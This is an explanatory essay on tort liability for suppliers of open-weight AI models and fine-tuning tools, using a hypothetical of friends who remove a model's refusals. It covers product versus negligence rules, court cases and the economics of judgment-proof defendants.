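# Liability of distributors of open-weight AI models when judgments cannot be collected

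## Open weights, fine-tuning tools and how damages are meant to deter

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained numerical parameters, called weights, anyone may download and run. Companies, universities and hobbyists publish such models, and other people copy them, alter them and build products on them. When one of these models plays a part in an injury, the injured person can sue the people who supplied it. These lawsuits are meant to compensate the injured person and give suppliers a reason to be careful. They may do neither when the supplier has little money, is beyond the court's reach or never gave a real name.

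Suppose three friends download a capable open-weight language model, train it further until it no longer refuses requests for malicious software, and upload it to a public website for free. A stranger uses it to write a program that locks the computers of a small clinic. A patient misses treatment and suffers a lasting injury. The police never find the stranger, so the patient sues the three friends and wins $4 million. The friends own two cars and some savings, which makes them judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages for which they are liable. The patient has an uncollectable judgment, a court award that the victim cannot turn into money.

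A current US lawsuit has some of the same features. According to WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), three Tennessee teenagers have added Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, to a suit over abuse images that someone made from their photographs. They allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's tools. Their claims include negligence, defective product design and public nuisance. These plaintiffs have a company to pursue, whereas the patient in the invented case can pursue only the three friends unless the law allows a claim against someone further up the chain.

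### From developer to user

A model's weights are the numbers in the calculations that turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer sets them through training, which means running the model on many examples and adjusting the weights along the way. Anyone who has the file of weights therefore has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private and lets customers send requests to its servers.

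Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its behaviour. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues note in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (2024) that a developer can use it to specialise a model for a task or remove its safety protections. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and that the gap would probably widen. Fine-tuning tools are software that reduces these requirements further, so that people with little expertise or money can fine-tune a model.

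In the clinic case, the original developer trained and published the base model, and the friends made an altered version. A host, which is a platform that stores other people's models and offers them for download, made that version available to the stranger. Often a business also builds the model into an application. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, describes what each participant decides. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. The host decides what to display about a model's origin, which checks to run on uploaded files and whom to give access. The application builder chooses what data and tools the system can reach and which actions need a person's approval. The essay concludes that each participant should answer for the decisions it controls. This is a sound guide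 to who could have prevented an injury, but it doesn't help determine who can pay for one.

Most of this traffic runs through one host, Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site holds more than two million models and describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the work of others. It also found that, among downloads of models less than a year old in the twelve months to August 2025, 33.8% were of models published by unaffiliated individuals, like the three friends, compared with 17.1% for Chinese organisations and 15.8% for American ones.

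Model family trees tend to be wide and shallow. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models, including an IBM base model with 146 derivatives, many of them made by outside developers. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) shows that most models either have no descendants or go through only one or two generations of fine-tuning, while 26 original models have more than a thousand descendants each. A victim who can trace the tree will often quickly reach a well-known developer. But tracing it is difficult because dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, according to research reviewed in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Uploaders mostly write the documentation by hand, and Stalnaker and colleagues point out that the chain can also branch and loop, since developers train new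 models on the output of old ones.

The models at the top of these trees are now strong, and Chinese companies dominate the field. Moonshot AI of Beijing published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. The technology site ITHome reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported that month. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that the company meant to fill a gap in the American market, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open model six to seven months behind the leading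 closed models in October 2026 on cyber capabilities, the ones that matter to the clinic. Across all capabilities, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January.

### What open release changes for liability

Suppliers can't recall open weights the way carmakers recall defective cars. A host can delete a model from its site, but as NTIA observed, people who already have the file can go on sharing it. Mistral released one of its earlier models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that there is no way to roll back every existing copy. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts at least 1,055 publishers of models without their original safeguards, 61% of them with only one such model, and finds that copies remain available after the original is removed. A supplier can still publish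 a warning or a corrected version, as open-source projects do when they find a security hole. But each user chooses whether to install the correction, and a user who wants the harmful version has reason to keep it. Nearly all the precautions that could protect people from harm therefore have to be taken before release.

The supplier of an open-weight model also has no record of how it is used, whereas a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can see each request. The class action involves both kinds of company. Its plaintiffs accuse SpaceXAI, the maker of the closed chatbot Grok, of failing to give the authorities an alleged perpetrator's internet address, which presupposes that the company had it. WXXI News notes that open-weight makers, a group that includes Stability AI, generally cannot see what users ask. A victim may therefore never learn who did the harm, and the only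 proof of which model that person used may be on the person's own computer. The largest models are a partial exception. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes, and ITHome reckons that even a heavily compressed copy of 1.4 terabytes is too big for a single consumer machine. Many of its users will have to rent hardware from a cloud company, which knows who its customers are.

Users can also remove the safeguards, as the friends in the example did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as relatively easy to remove. The difference from closed models is one of degree, because NTIA found that users can get around some of the safeguards in closed models too. Developers can also take precautions before release. Moonshot took cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the company's own measurement, reported in Metro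 Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solved 81% of the problems on one hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Courts will have to judge many precautions that, like this one, are real but have a modest effect.

Finally, the supplier usually charges nothing. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that open licences often let other firms run, host, adapt and build on a model without a fee. Moonshot's licence does this, though a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. A free release produces no list of customers and no sales revenue to set aside for damages or spend on insurance. It also raises the question of whether the release counts as supplying a product. Large developers can earn money in other ways. Amazon, for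 example, gives Ergo away and sells the use of it on its own cloud service, but the three friends have no such business.

### What the victim has to prove

These suits fall under tort law, which lets a person claim money for a wrongful injury without having had a contract with the wrongdoer. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. The usual claim is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for failing to take reasonable care. The patient would have to prove four things.

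- Duty: the friends owed the patient reasonable care, although they had never met. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) takes the view that AI developers, as professionals, owe a duty to their customers and may owe one to other people as well. Existing law points both ways. In many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable to the person that customer later hurts. On the other hand, the founder of Drupal argues that an open-source project is not responsible merely because someone used its code to run a fraudulent website.
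- Breach: the friends fell short of reasonable care. One well-known test, which some scholars dispute, compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A person who skips a precaution is careless if B is smaller than P × L, where P is the probability that the precaution would have removed. Professional custom matters too. Under the English *Bolam* rule, a professional who follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts is not negligent. Custom among people who release models is still unsettled.
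- Causation: the breach led to the injury. A developer can reply that a user who deliberately defeated the safeguards broke the chain of events. To succeed, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user got around the safeguards, and possibly that the safeguards had been adequate. Without records of use, a supplier of open weights may struggle on the first point. The friends could hardly run this defence anyway, since they took the safeguards out themselves. The original developer could run it by pointing at the friends.
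- Harm: the patient suffered an injury that the law compensates. Nobody would dispute this one in the clinic case.

Strict liability does not require a breach of duty, so the defendant is liable for the harm even if it was careful. American courts usually keep this rule for abnormally dangerous activities, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that it also applies to many questions of product liability. Product liability rules make commercial makers and sellers liable for defective products. The victim generally does not have to prove carelessness but must prove a manufacturing fault, a defective design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. The claim against Stability AI is about design, because the plaintiffs say that the company knew how to restrict its model and chose not to in later versions.

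The choice of rule makes a large difference to the patient. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. By contrast, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of fault, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

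### Deterrence and compensation

The idea that damages prevent harm rests on comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it avoids. Suppose the friends could have spent $20,000 in time and computing to test their model before release and filter out its worst abilities, and that this would have cut the chance of the $4 million injury from 2% to 1%. The precaution would have reduced the expected harm by 1% of $4 million, or $40,000, so it was worth taking. Without liability, the friends save $20,000 by skipping it, and the patient bears the extra risk.

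Liability moves that risk onto the friends. Under strict liability, they face $80,000 in expected damages (2% of $4 million) if they do nothing. If they take the precaution, they face $60,000, made up of its $20,000 cost and $40,000 in expected damages from the remaining risk. Under negligence, doing nothing still costs them an expected $80,000, but taking the precaution costs only $20,000, because a careful supplier owes no damages. Taking care is therefore cheaper for the friends under either rule, but strict liability still leaves them with $40,000 in expected damages, which may persuade them not to release the model at all. Calo thinks negligence is enough to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, and gives computer security as a field where it has done so.

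These figures assume that the friends expect to pay the whole $4 million if they lose. If they expect to pay less, the calculation changes, even though the legal rule and the size of the injury stay the same.

Deterrence is the effect that the prospect of liability has on what suppliers do before anyone is hurt, and compensation is the money the injured person receives afterwards. A single payment of damages can achieve both, but either can occur without the other. If a regulator fines a company and the money goes to the treasury, the company has a reason to take care but the victim gets nothing. In the clinic case, the patient goes without compensation because the three friends have no money when the judgment arrives. Deterrence had already failed on the day they released the model if they knew then that they could never pay such a sum. A public fund that paid the patient in full would provide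 compensation but give future developers in the same position no more reason to test their models.

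## Whether a free release counts as supplying a product

The cost of a judgment can influence the three friends only if some rule of law makes them liable. They sold nothing and uploaded a file of numbers. Product liability would help the patient most, because it moves part of the burden of proof onto the supplier. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes California's standard jury instruction on defective design, which requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the injury. The plaintiff then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider, among other things, how likely and how grave the harm was and what a safer design would have cost. The patient could use this rule only if the altered model is a product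 and the friends' upload is a distribution that the law covers.

### Whether a model is a product

For a long time, American courts did not treat software as a product. Many of them rely on the product liability volume of the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of state law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" and includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Berbari and Laws collect rulings that applied the tangibility requirement. One federal court rejected a product claim over video games because ideas and expressive content are not products. Other rulings classed Amazon's website and Airbnb's marketplace as services. According to Stegmaier and Alexander (2026), who write from the defendants' side,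 contract law governed consumer software disputes almost exclusively for nearly fifty years.

Courts have started to treat some app features as products, though not consistently. In 2023 the federal judge overseeing the consolidated suits over social media addiction considered each allegedly defective function separately, rather than asking whether a whole platform was a product. She found a tangible counterpart for every function she examined and let the design claims proceed (Bexis 2025). A 2024 ruling on Uber used the same method and found some of the app's safety features similar enough to products. It treated background checks and customer support as services, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Does Product Liability Have Physical Boundaries?* A California state judge held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but allowed negligence claims against them. *Are Apps Products?*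 (Sanchez 2026) attributes the inconsistency to a lack of guiding authority from higher courts.

In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that Lyft's app was a product. Assailants who had used the app as riders killed a man, and the suit alleged that the app was defective because it did not properly verify who its riders were. The trial court dismissed the claims, and Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025) explains that the appeal depended on whether the app was a product. The case matters for open-weight models because the direct wrongdoers were criminals, as they would be in most cases of misuse.

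The leading decision on an AI model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her son Sewell died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. The company argued that it provided a service. The federal trial judge in Florida ruled that the mother could bring product claims about the app's design, but not about ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. The complaint alleged several design defects: the app did not confirm users' ages, it had no way to report problems, it gave its characters human mannerisms, and users could not exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

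Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Ramakrishnan reads it as holding that such chatbots are products. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after the ruling and reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Either way, a trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss does not bind other courts.

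Events in 2026 have not resolved the question. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addicted a young user, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court had declined to extend product liability to the platforms. In June the judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Meta said it expected a reversal on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Twelve suits against OpenAI, now before one court in San Francisco, raise the question directly, since OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) said appellate courts would probably take up the issue before the end of the decade. Early in the year the Washington Supreme Court reinstated suits against Amazon over the suicides of teenagers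 who had swallowed a chemical, as Law360's *Product Liability* (2026) reports, but those suits don't settle the question because a chemical is clearly a product.

These rulings apply awkwardly to open weights. OpenAI's argument is harder for an open-weight supplier to make, because the user takes a complete copy and runs it without further help, much as a buyer takes home a machine. But most of the defects in *Garcia* belonged to an app, and a bare file of weights has no sign-up page for checking ages and no button for reporting problems. The design choices left to challenge are the training data, the abilities the developer left in, and the safeguards. The patient would complain that the friends trained the refusals out, which is a complaint about design, and a working program did the damage, not an idea. A plaintiff who objects to what a model told someone would have a harder time.

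### Whether giving it away is a commercial distribution

Section 1 of the Third Restatement applies to anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, whether or not they charge for them. Section 20(b) includes those who provide products to promote their use or "some other commercial activity", so a shampoo company that hands out free samples is liable for a bad batch. But the distributor needs a business purpose. The Second Restatement gives the example of a housewife who sells a neighbour a jar of jam on one occasion. She is not strictly liable, even though she took money.

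Ramakrishnan applies this test to a developer that publishes a model without adequately checking whether it encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads the model, which then induces the teenager to self-harm. If the developer released the model for commercial advantage, he thinks product liability arguably applies, though this is not entirely clear. If it had no such motive, the release is "almost certainly not a commercial distribution". By commercial advantage he means commoditising the complement, or giving one thing away so that people buy more of another. Amazon's release of Ergo looks like this, and Moonshot's terms for large resellers also suggest a commercial plan.

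Other releases are harder to classify, such as when a start-up publishes a model to impress investors or a student publishes one in the hope of a job. Courts would have to decide how direct the commercial benefit must be, and a plaintiff would need evidence of motive that is probably in the supplier's own records. The three friends uploaded their version for free and had nothing else to sell, so they are closer to the housewife with the jam. The test therefore tends to cover the companies that could pay a judgment but not the individuals who couldn't.

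Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical to argue against dropping the test and applying product liability to every release. Suppose a developer with no commercial motive publishes a model that will tell users where nearby tall buildings are, even after they show clear signs of suicidal intent. A hobbyist builds the model into an application and puts it online for the public. Product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so if the developer's free release counts as a distribution, the hobbyist's does too, and the hobbyist becomes liable for a defect that someone else created. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the developer should pay but far less plausible that the hobbyist should.

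Courts could make an exception for the hobbyist, and Ramakrishnan considers which of the usual reasons for strict liability would support one. California courts ask whether the defendant can press the manufacturer for a safer product, can spread the cost of injuries along the chain of distribution, and may be the only member of that chain whom the victim can reach. The hobbyist has no influence over the developer and no customers among whom to spread costs. But if the developer is anonymous or abroad, the hobbyist may well be the only person available to sue. So the argument for an exception is weakest where a judgment against the developer could not be collected. Ramakrishnan also objects more broadly that each such exception makes the law less predictable. In reply, courts could use the words "engaged in the business" to separate an organisation that regularly publishes models from a person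 who builds one app. That would cover some non-profit developers without covering the hobbyist, though it would still leave out the friends.

### Fine-tuning tools

The people who wrote the software the friends used to retrain their model are a step further removed from the harm. A fine-tuning tool that runs on the user's own computer works much like a machine, taking in a model and some data and producing a changed model. It expresses few ideas, so under the reasoning in *Garcia* there is a fair argument that it is a product. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own servers for a customer is easier to describe as providing a service.

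Whether the tool's release is commercial depends on the same facts as it does for a model. Volunteers who maintain a free tool have no business to promote, but a company that gives a tool away to sell computing time falls within the wording of section 20(b).

Even then, the plaintiff would have to show that the tool was defective, and a tool that fine-tunes models as its makers intended may not be. The closest rules are those for component suppliers. Under section 5 of the Third Restatement, such a supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into the finished product and the integration causes the defect and the harm. Courts have usually not held suppliers liable for standard components that someone else adapted to a dangerous use. A general tool that thousands of people use to teach models medical vocabulary or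 a new language fits that description, but a tool whose only function is to remove a model's refusals does not, because its maker designed it for the dangerous use.

In *Garcia*, the mother claimed that Google had supplied a component of the chatbot. The judge held that this claim would fail if it meant only that the chatbot's makers had used technology similar to what Google had made public. It survived because the complaint also alleged that Google contributed its own technology and supplied computing services that it tailored to the company's needs. A tool maker who publishes software for everyone and never deals with the friends looks more like Google under the version of the claim that would have failed. The developer of the base model is in a weaker position because the version that the stranger downloaded contains its actual weights, not merely a similar technique.

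### Negligence when a criminal misuses the model

Negligence requires neither a product nor a sale. Under the general rule in the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers this the main reason to build AI liability on negligence. Negligence applies to free releases, weights a thief steals from a careless developer, and models a company uses only internally, none of which involves commercial distribution. Recent plaintiffs have also had some success with it. The California jury's verdict rested on negligence, and in *Lemmon v. Snap* a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat speed filter their sons were using when they died in a high-speed crash. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* notes that the theory there was negligent design.

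The friends would answer that the stranger, not they, attacked the clinic. In general, that isn't enough. According to Ramakrishnan, the duty of care extends to conduct that enables a criminal to do harm, although courts sometimes make exceptions for reasons of policy or fairness. They often refuse to make one when a criminal has stolen something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was foreseeable and severe. The Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that someone who keeps anthrax owes a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing. Under the Second Restatement, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what makes the conduct careless. This describes the friends well, because they trained their model to help with malicious software, and the danger of doing so is that someone will use it to write malicious software.

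The original developer's liability is less certain. It also released something that criminals could use, but it built in refusals, and its model has many lawful uses. A court would probably find a duty, and the dispute would then be about breach, where the benefits of open release count in the developer's favour. In *Garcia* the judge found a duty because the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. A developer of open weights has that control only until it publishes the file. Its lawyers can argue that it could do nothing about the attack, while the patient's lawyers can argue that it should have exercised control when it decided to publish. A court might also decline to impose a duty for fear of discouraging useful releases. Ramakrishnan rejects the further defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented what the model did. A developer who knowingly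 releases something that it cannot make safe risks punitive damages.

Stegmaier and Alexander think courts are already stretching these principles. They point to the opioid litigation, in which local governments sued drug makers, distributors and pharmacies for the cost of addiction, including addiction to street drugs the defendants never sold. They expect similar suits against software companies, and warn that a third party's crime may no longer be a defence. Many opioid suits relied on public nuisance, which the Tennessee plaintiffs also claim against Stability AI. The supreme courts of Oklahoma and Ohio have since refused to apply public nuisance law to the sale of products, though a federal appeals court revived one such claim from West Virginia.

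### Proof that this model caused the harm

Even if the court accepts that the friends owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, the patient still has to prove that the stranger used their model and not one of the many others available, and open weights leave no company logs to check. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. He argues that strict liability would do nothing to offset that reason, whereas under negligence, choosing a riskier release without good grounds can itself be the breach. He is right about this, but a finding of negligence helps the patient only if there is some evidence that the stranger used the friends' model.

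The patient also has to show that the supplier's carelessness caused the injury. If the original developer skipped a test, for example, the patient must show that the test would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard that would have stopped the attack. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that plaintiffs will often be unable to show this, because nobody can trace the cause of a model's behaviour through its inner workings, and that strict liability should therefore replace negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly relax the requirement when a whole class of deserving plaintiffs would otherwise lose. When a company leaves out a warning, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of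 a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

These doctrines address Weil's argument fairly well, but they help less with identifying whose model caused the harm. The closest precedent is the litigation over DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. The daughters could not identify who had made the pills, so California's highest court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Unlike the DES makers' pills, which were the same drug, open-weight models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Download counts also miss the copies that people pass on to each other, so a court would have trouble calculating each distributor's share.

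### Why a licence disclaimer does not bind the patient

Nearly all software licences offer the software "as is", without any warranty, and limit the supplier's liability. These terms bind only the supplier and the person who accepts the licence. If a company builds a product on a free model and loses money when it fails, the disclaimer may well defeat its claim, because American courts have mostly left such purely financial losses to contract law since the mid-1990s. The patient accepted no licence, so a contract between the friends and the stranger cannot waive the patient's rights.

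Under a rule called privity of contract, courts once let a person injured by bad food sue only the seller they had dealt with, not the factory. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) traces the end of that rule to the early twentieth century, when industrial food production grew and courts began to hold that canners and bottlers owed care to whoever ate or drank their goods. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, uses this history to question a similar belief about software, that someone who gives code away promises nothing and therefore owes nothing. That belief is a reasonable account of what recipients can demand, but it doesn't settle what the donor owes to people who never received the code.

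### Choi's case against immunity for open source

Open-source developers have rarely faced tort claims, and many people assume they are immune. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) argues that this supposed immunity has no sound basis and that people who release AI models for free owe ordinary care. The earlier paper on software works out most of the steps in this argument.

One objection to open-source immunity is that it rests on an appeal to charity, and most states have abandoned immunity for charities. The appeal is that contributors are mostly unpaid and give their work to the public, so suing them over its flaws seems ungrateful. Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. From the 1940s, most courts and legislatures abandoned it, reasoning that doing good does not excuse injuring people and that charities could now buy liability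 insurance. Even before then, the doctrine protected only charitable institutions. Individuals who volunteered to help had to take the same care as anyone else, so it would not have covered individual open-source contributors.

Choi then looks at cases where lawmakers did want to protect donors. Companies were throwing food away for fear of lawsuits, so California passed a law in 1977 to shield people who donated it, and the other states followed. In 1996 Congress passed the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act, which protects those who give apparently wholesome food in good faith, but not those whose gross negligence or intentional misconduct injures someone. With donated blood, some early courts treated infected blood like spoiled food and applied strict liability. At the time nobody could reliably detect hepatitis in donated blood, and strict liability might have bankrupted blood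 banks, so almost every legislature barred it but left negligence liability in place. Some courts later allowed juries to find the whole industry's customary practice unreasonable, probably because of evidence that blood banks had ignored readily available safeguards. Since society values food and blood at least as highly as free code, Choi concludes that the social value of open source cannot justify a complete exemption either.

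The premise most open to attack is that the immunity really rests on charity. Choi describes two other arguments for it, that legal costs would destroy the innovation open source produces and that publishing code is free expression. He replies to the first that legislatures heard the same fears about food and blood and still required some care. On the second, he accepts that the US Constitution protects source code that communicates ideas, and proposes a safe harbour for research. Academics would publish on separate platforms that signal the code is not for real use, and only accredited researchers would have access where safety is critical. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, takes a similar position on AI, with the same standards for open and proprietary models and a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. However, a model that only accredited researchers can download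 is no longer open-weight, so the strictest version of the safe harbour does not protect open-weight releases.

The analogies also fit some injuries better than others. Tainted food and infected blood harm the person who receives them because the donation is defective, and a model that gives a user dangerously bad medical advice is comparable. But the stranger who attacked the clinic received exactly what he wanted, and someone else was injured. The case for a duty has to come from the rules on enabling crime when the harm comes from this kind of misuse. The history of donations only removes the objection that the friends were being generous.

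Choi leaves open how much care a donor of free code should owe. Under ordinary negligence, jurors would decide for themselves what was reasonable. Under a professional standard, they would defer to the customs of software developers, and under gross negligence, donors would be liable only for obvious failures. He thinks the choice should depend on whether society has too little free code or too much bad code, and he leans towards the professional standard. A federal law already gives some protection to individual volunteers for non-profit organisations. The choice may hardly matter for the friends, because deliberately removing a safeguard against malicious software could fail any of the tests. A developer that ran the usual checks and missed something would pass the gross negligence test but might fail the ordinary negligence test.

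The law professor Marc Franklin observed in 1972 that patients who caught hepatitis from transfusions rarely sued the blood donor, partly because they had little chance of collecting damages. Choi acknowledges that many open-source contributors are judgment-proof too, but he still wants the law to hold them liable. He compares patent law, where nobody can be liable for encouraging an infringement unless someone has actually infringed. He also hopes that the risk of liability will discourage careless amateurs from publishing, though it can deter only those who expect a judgment to cost them something.

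## How uncollectable damages weaken deterrence

The three friends in the clinic case can lose only their two cars and their savings, so their decision about testing the model depends on how much they own as well as how badly someone could be hurt. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the example of a person with assets of $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000 because either one would take everything the person owns.

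The expected harm from releasing a model is p × D, where p is the chance that the release leads to an injury and D is the damage. What the supplier expects to pay is often much smaller:

expected payment = p × q × min(D, A)

A is the value of the assets a court could reach, and min(D, A) is the smaller of the damage and those assets. The other factor, q, is the chance that the victim identifies the supplier, sues and wins. A supplier who is certain to face a judgment if harm occurs, and able to pay it in full, expects to pay p × D, the full expected harm. Any other supplier weighs the cost of a precaution against only part of the harm it would prevent.

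Shavell's model includes only the limit on assets. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates this problem from the chance that the injurer escapes liability, which earlier writers had treated as the same problem. A low probability of being held liable (q) reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, whereas the injurer's assets (A) cap the payment. Halving q would halve the expected payment for both a hobbyist and Amazon, but halving Amazon's assets would not change its expected payment for a $4 million injury. Suppliers of open weights tend to have a low q whatever their wealth, because they keep no record of use.

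### A hobbyist with $50,000

Suppose a hobbyist with $50,000 is about to publish a fine-tuned model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. Extra testing would cost $500 and halve that chance. This would cut the expected harm from $10,000 to $5,000, so the testing is well worth doing.

The hobbyist will skip the testing. Even if the victim is certain to sue and win, the hobbyist's expected payment is only $50 (0.1% of $50,000). Under strict liability, spending $500 on testing would reduce that payment to $25. Under negligence, it would save the whole $50, which is still only a tenth of the cost.

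Testing would be worthwhile for the hobbyist only with assets of at least $1 million under strict liability, or $500,000 under negligence. More generally, if a precaution costs c and cuts the chance of harm from p₀ to p₁, it becomes worthwhile once A reaches c ÷ (q × (p₀ − p₁)) under strict liability, or c ÷ (q × p₀) under negligence, as long as these thresholds are no larger than D. The friends' $20,000 test, which would have cut a 2% risk to 1%, requires assets of $2 million under strict liability and $1 million under negligence. All of these amounts are well below the damage, so liability can affect a supplier's behaviour even if the supplier could not pay a judgment in full, provided that the precaution is cheap compared with the harm.

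A low q is harder to make up for. If the victim had only a 1-in-10 chance of winning a judgment, the hobbyist would need $10 million, the entire damage, for strict liability to make testing worthwhile. Below 1 in 10, no amount of wealth would be enough, since even a supplier who could pay in full would expect to save less than the $500 that testing costs. Under negligence, the threshold is 1 in 20. A rich company that publishes open weights could therefore have as little reason to take a precaution as a poor one if victims can rarely prove that its model was involved.

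The two factors also affect each other. According to *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002), a victim will sue only if the money left after the defendant has paid its own lawyers exceeds the victim's legal costs. If each side would spend $30,000 on a trial, the hobbyist would have only $20,000 left, less than the victim would spend to get it. A victim who knew this would not sue, so q would be zero and the hobbyist would have no financial reason to take any care.

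Having few assets also affects whether the hobbyist releases the model. Someone who had to bear the whole loss would publish only if doing so was worth more than $5,500 to them ($500 for testing plus $5,000 for the remaining risk), but the hobbyist will publish if it is worth more than $50. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The comparison is imperfect for free models because the hobbyist also has no financial reason to count the gains to people who download them. Under negligence, even a rich supplier may release too much, because it pays nothing for the harm that remains once it has taken care. Weil uses this point in his case for strict liability.

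*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, in which firms take less care because they could not pay the full damages. Cristian Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, adds that the effect applies to companies with considerable assets only when the potential catastrophe is large.

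### Why negligence can work with less money

In the hobbyist's case, negligence needed half the assets that strict liability did to produce proper care. Shavell proved a general version of this result. Under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and the amount of care rises gradually with their wealth. Under negligence, they behave the same way up to a certain level of assets, then jump to the full care the law requires. This level is below the damage they could cause, so there is a range in which negligence produces proper care and strict liability does not. This happens because taking care removes liability entirely under negligence but only lowers the chance of paying under strict liability.

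Negligence's advantage over strict liability depends on how much of the risk a precaution removes. If it removes nearly all of the risk, a supplier needs almost the same assets under either rule to have an incentive to take it. If it removes a tenth, the supplier needs ten times as much under strict liability as under negligence. Many precautions for open-weight models may be of this weaker kind, such as filtering cybersecurity data, which lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hard test by less than ten percentage points. Negligence therefore looks most attractive for the sort of precaution that suppliers of open weights can take.

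Ramakrishnan builds on this to defend a negligence standard for AI developers. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a powerful model. A cautious release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and a looser, more profitable one carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, the cautious release improves its chance of convincing a jury that it took reasonable care.

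The precaution in this example limits the size of the disaster but doesn't change its probability. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest proved in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (2003) that strict liability produces either full care or none for this kind of precaution. Reducing the damage saves the injurer nothing unless the damage falls below the injurer's total assets. Suppose the cautious release would earn the developer $1 billion less. Under strict liability, the developer would choose it only with assets of at least $1.1 trillion, because it would give up the $1 billion and still face $10 billion in expected damages. Under negligence, assets of $100 billion would be enough if the developer were sure that a jury would hold it liable for the looser release but not for the cautious one.

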